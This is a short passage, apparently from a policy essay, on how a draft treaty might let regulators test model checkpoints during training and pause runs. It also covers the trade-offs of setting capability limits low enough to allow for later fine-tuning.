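Regulators could shorten the delay by testing the model during training. The draft treaty would let its technical body request saved copies of the model and pause a run if they showed worrying capabilities or behavior. For the search assistant, inspectors might test a copy every 50 updates and stop the run when the model became too good at unattended work. But the first copy to fail would already be a banned model, and the inspectors would have to make sure nobody had kept it. The last copy that passed might also exceed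 the limit after a little fine-tuning, as Kimi-Dev's quick conversion into an agent suggests. Regulators would have to set the limit low enough to allow for that, which would stop more companies from finishing legitimate tools.
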